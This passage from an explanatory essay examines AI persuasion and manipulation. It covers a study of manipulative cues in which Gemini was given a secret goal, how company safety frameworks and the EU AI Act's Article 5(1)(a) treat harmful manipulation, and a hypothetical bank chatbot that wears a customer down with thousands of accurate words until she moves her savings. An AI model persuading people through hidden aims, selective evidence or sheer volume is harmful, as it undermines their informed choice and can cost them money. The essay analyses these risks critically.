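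The eight cues cover pressure and threats much better than selective evidence or hidden aims. When the researchers told Gemini not to deceive anyone, more than 90% of its replies on policy contained none of the cues. But the model still had a secret goal and argued for one side, so those conversations weren't rational persuasion by the researchers' own definition. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge a separate limitation of the outcome measure, which counts everyone who changed their mind, whether because of manipulation or a good argument.

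### Persuasion in safety frameworks

DeepMind used some of these results in its safety reporting on Gemini 3 Pro. Leading AI companies have frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and the companies have disagreed about whether the frameworks should cover persuasion.

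OpenAI included persuasion as a risk category in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and the following year it rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium. In April 2025 it removed the category, saying it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on other dangers, such as weapons and automated AI research.

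Like DeepMind, the EU treats harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four such risks, and the other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

A framework about catastrophes could reasonably leave out persuasion. If reach matters more than persuasive power, as McKenna's argument suggests, a threshold for persuasive skill could miss the more serious danger. But removing the category also removes a reason to test models before release, and usage rules do little about a model that others can download and run themselves.

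### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers companies that supply AI systems as well as those that use them, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A breach has three elements, and all of them must be present:

1. **A technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
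2. **A distorted decision.** The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
3. **Significant harm.** This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Under the first element, a film with split-second images of damaged lungs would be subliminal, and a chatbot that pretends to be a customer's relative would be deceptive. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission says that a system can fall under the ban if it learns manipulative techniques that nobody designed, although the word "purposefully" seems to require somebody to have intended the manipulation. The Commission doesn't treat every false statement as a deceptive technique, and it is more lenient on a model that simply makes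 mistakes if the supplier has warned people about its limitations.

The second element excludes influence that changes only what people believe. If a chatbot lied to Martin about the Moon landings and he didn't act any differently as a result, it wouldn't have broken this law. The third element excludes trivial decisions, such as buying the wrong brand of soap. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. A chatbot that tricked a diabetic man into giving up his insulin would clearly meet all three elements.

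The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The persuader should be open about what the system is for, give relevant and accurate information, and support people's ability to evaluate that information and choose freely. This is close to asking for disclosure and a fair selection of evidence. But a company that falls short hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the other two elements must also be present. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

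Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, while their own definition also includes attempts that cause no further harm. Each definition suits its purpose. Letting regulators fine companies for every misleading sentence would give them enormous power over speech, and a developer testing a model before release cannot yet measure the harm it causes users.

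### What the rules leave out

The table compares what each approach covers. Many of the entries are interpretations, because none of these documents has a separate rule for each problem.

| Problem | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Yes | Yes, in sincere assertions | Only some, such as false promises | If deceptive and seriously harmful |
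| Selective evidence | In earlier versions, and probably still | Yes, if it misleads | No | Perhaps, if it deceives and does serious harm |
| Hidden aims | Yes for the model's own aims, less clearly for a developer's | Yes, as a warning sign of manipulation | No, though their definition requires openness | Only with a distorted decision and serious harm |
| Missing standing | Partly, by leaving decisions to the user | Partly, by not volunteering opinions | No | No |
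| Sheer volume | Only through general support for human agency | Only through general respect for people's reasoning | No | Only if it is a manipulative technique and does serious harm |
| Persistence | Only through general support for human agency | Only through general respect for people's reasoning | Only if it involves guilt, conformity or false urgency | Only if it is a manipulative technique and does serious harm |

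All of these rules cover at least some falsehoods, which are the easiest problem to detect. The companies' rules go further than the law on selective evidence and hidden aims. Another part of the Act requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't tell users what view the AI has been set up to promote. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment would have met this requirement.

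Standing is the hardest problem to write a rule for, because it depends on relationships and timing, as it did with Alice and Bertha. A model's developer can't know these in advance, and a law specifying them would be far too detailed. Telling a model not to volunteer opinions on divisive subjects is a crude substitute. It would have kept Alice quiet, but it would also keep a chatbot quiet in some cases where a close friend ought to speak up.

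The companies could do more to limit how much their models write, which they can control. OpenAI asked models in 2024 to be "thorough but efficient", but this was advice about style, and by October 2026 the company had dropped most of its detailed style guidance so that models could follow users' preferences. That seems sensible when someone wants a long answer about medieval history, but less so when the length itself helps to persuade people, as it appears to have done in the contests against champion debaters.

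### An honest argument of 12,000 words

Suppose Ruth, who lives in the EU, has €20,000 in a savings account. Her bank's chatbot tells her at the start that the bank would like her to move the money into one of its investment funds, and that the bank will earn a fee if she does. Everything the chatbot tells her is true, and it explains that the fund could lose a third of its value in a bad year. But it answers each of her short questions with about 300 words, and after 40 replies it has sent her about 12,000.

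Reading that much takes about 50 minutes. If the chatbot makes claims as densely as the unrestricted AI did in the 2026 contests, Ruth has received about 230 of them. Checking them all at two minutes each would take her nearly eight hours. She gets tired, decides that the bank must be right, and moves the money.

The chatbot has been honest and has no hidden agenda. One could argue that 12,000 words don't strengthen anyone's ability to choose, but if the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, the bank can probably override the default on human agency. OpenAI's red line would apply only if overwhelming thousands of customers with accurate text counted as manipulation or as undermining their autonomy, and its wording leaves unclear whether it does.

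If it runs on Claude, whether it is manipulating Ruth depends largely on why its replies are so long. Anthropic allows Claude to give evidence and arguments, and Ruth kept asking questions. A model acting in her interests would probably still offer a summary or suggest that she wait a day before deciding. But if the bank had asked for long replies because tired customers agree more often, Claude would be exploiting a weakness. The bank would also have disclosed its aim but not its method, which it probably wouldn't want to explain to Ruth.

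Akbulut and colleagues would probably count no manipulative cues, since the chatbot never frightened Ruth, made her feel guilty or told her to hurry. Their other measure would record that she had changed her mind and committed her money. Neither measure would detect that she had stopped weighing the arguments, although they define rational persuasion as requiring evidence that withstands scrutiny.

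Under the AI Act, the bank's openness and accuracy count strongly in its favour. A regulator would have to show that the length was a purposefully manipulative technique, which would be much easier if the bank had tested several lengths and kept the one that wore people down. It would also have to show that the length appreciably impaired Ruth's ability to decide, that she would otherwise have left her money where it was, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The regulator might be able to show such harm if the €20,000 is all she has and she needs it next year. If she is thirty and has other savings, the fund may suit her, and in that case the bank has not breached Article 5(1)(a), even if she was very tired when she agreed.
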